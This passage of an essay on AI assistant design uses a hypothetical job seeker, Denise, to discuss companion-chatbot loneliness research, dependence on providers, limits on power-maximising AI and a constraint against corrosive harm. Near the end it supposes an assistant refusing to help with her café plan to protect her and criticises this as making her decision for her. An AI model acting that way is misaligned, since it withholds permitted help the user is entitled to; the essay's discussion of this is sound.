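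Three or four weeks may be too short to find an effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the AI companion service Character.AI for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, and people whose social lives were already getting worse may have been more likely to keep using one. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

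It is too early to conclude that chatbots isolate people, particularly those who use them for a few minutes a day. But in the better-controlled trial, there was no sign that a chatbot's company reduces loneliness, whereas calls from human volunteers reduced it within four weeks in the Texas trial. The two trials had different participants, so this is not a direct comparison. Still, designers currently have no good reason to count time with an assistant as affiliation.

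They could instead ask how often Denise sees people, whether anyone would collect a prescription for her, and whether she would do the same for them. An assistant might still raise these scores by sending her to gatherings she doesn't enjoy. To guard against this kind of problem, Heitzig and Potham limit how hard their AI maximises its measure of power, because the measure will almost certainly leave out something important. Friendship is at least as hard to measure, so the same caution is appropriate.

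### When the provider changes the service

Suppose Denise comes to rely on the assistant to store her applications, remind her of appointments and talk her through bad evenings. The company that runs it could raise the price, replace the model with one she finds cold, or close the service. If the chance of such a change is 3 per cent a month, the chance of two years without one is 0.97²⁴, or about 48 per cent, so she cannot count on keeping the assistant's help for long.

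London and Heidari argue that once a person relies on a system for something important, its faults threaten her freedom to live as she wants. A company that controls an essential service can also threaten to lock people out unless they agree to its terms. For instance, a recruitment site might demand more personal information from job seekers who cannot find vacancies anywhere else. Denise is in much the same position as Ruth, whose landlord could evict her whenever he liked. Even if the company is considerate, Denise may hesitate to refuse its requests.

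Emotional dependence would make losing the service worse. Fang and colleagues used a measure of dependence that includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, which users would feel if a provider withdrew it.

One way to protect Denise is to make sure she would lose little without the assistant. If it helps her write a good application and explains why it is good, she can write the next one herself. Heitzig and Potham admit that their AI would need an extra incentive to reduce people's dependence on it. They suggest making it assume a small chance, at any time, that it will start acting at random or even trying to minimise people's power. An assistant that assumed this would have a reason to put Denise in touch with her old colleagues soon. Designers could check whether this reduced dependence by asking volunteers to manage without the assistant for a fortnight.

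Some people will always need the service, and teaching them to do without it would be cruel. The man with the failing memory will not learn to plan his own meals. For him, security has to come from the provider or the law. He needs long notice of any change, a copy of his records that another service can use, and perhaps a public guarantee that some equivalent will be available. As with Nussbaum's constitutional rights, these protections do little unless someone can enforce them for him.

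### Offering opportunities and avoiding corrosive harm

Most of these objections apply to an assistant that tries to produce as many fertile functionings as possible. They are weaker against one that offers people real opportunities for such functionings and lets them decide whether to use them.

If the job club charges £8 a session and is two bus rides away, Denise has only a formal opportunity to attend. The assistant could look for a free club nearby, check when the last bus leaves, or help her write an awkward first message to a former colleague. This help makes it easier for her to accept without making it harder to refuse. If she refuses, the assistant might ask once whether the suggestion could be improved, and then drop the subject.

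Designers could add a constraint that the assistant must not cause corrosive disadvantages, even when the expected benefits are larger. Suppose Denise has authorised it to pay her bills, and it finds a training course that would raise her expected earnings by £2,000. Paying for the course now would use up her rent money and create a 10 per cent chance of eviction. An assistant that only weighed expected benefits against expected harms would pay if it valued avoiding eviction at less than £20,000 (£2,000 divided by 0.1). Under the constraint, it would pay only if Denise understood the risk and told it to go ahead.

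The evidence for the constraint is stronger than the evidence for the aim. The comparison of strict and lenient judges gives good reason to think that losing a home damages income and health, but the evidence that making friends leads to a job is less convincing. An assistant can therefore be fairly firm about avoiding eviction and more tentative about recommending that someone join a club.

London and Heidari forbid an AI to push anyone below the minimum level of a fundamental capability, but they assess this at the time of the interaction. A corrosive disadvantage may start while a person is still above the minimum and then spread, as when someone misses a payment, falls into debt and loses their flat. The constraint should therefore also cover foreseeable later effects.

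It also needs a sensible baseline. Heitzig and Potham consider requiring that people's long-term power never fall below its initial level, but warn that this may be impossible. Denise's prospects, for example, may get worse whatever the assistant does. It would be better to compare each action with what would probably have happened without it. Even then, designers have to allow a small increase in risk, because almost any advice might turn out badly. There is no formula for how much to allow.

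The constraint covers harm that the assistant causes, not risks that Denise knowingly takes. If she decides to spend her savings on opening a café, the assistant should tell her plainly that she could lose her home, and can then help with the business plan. If it refused in order to protect her, it would be making the decision for her, and she might well go ahead without its help and do worse.

Somebody still has to choose which opportunities the assistant suggests and which harms it avoids. If a council chooses badly, residents can vote it out, but the users of an assistant may never learn what its designers chose. A company could borrow Wolff and de-Shalit's method by publishing its list of functionings and revising it with members of the public, including people who are isolated or out of work. It could also let each user change the list. Denise might keep the warnings about her rent and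 switch off the suggestions about clubs.
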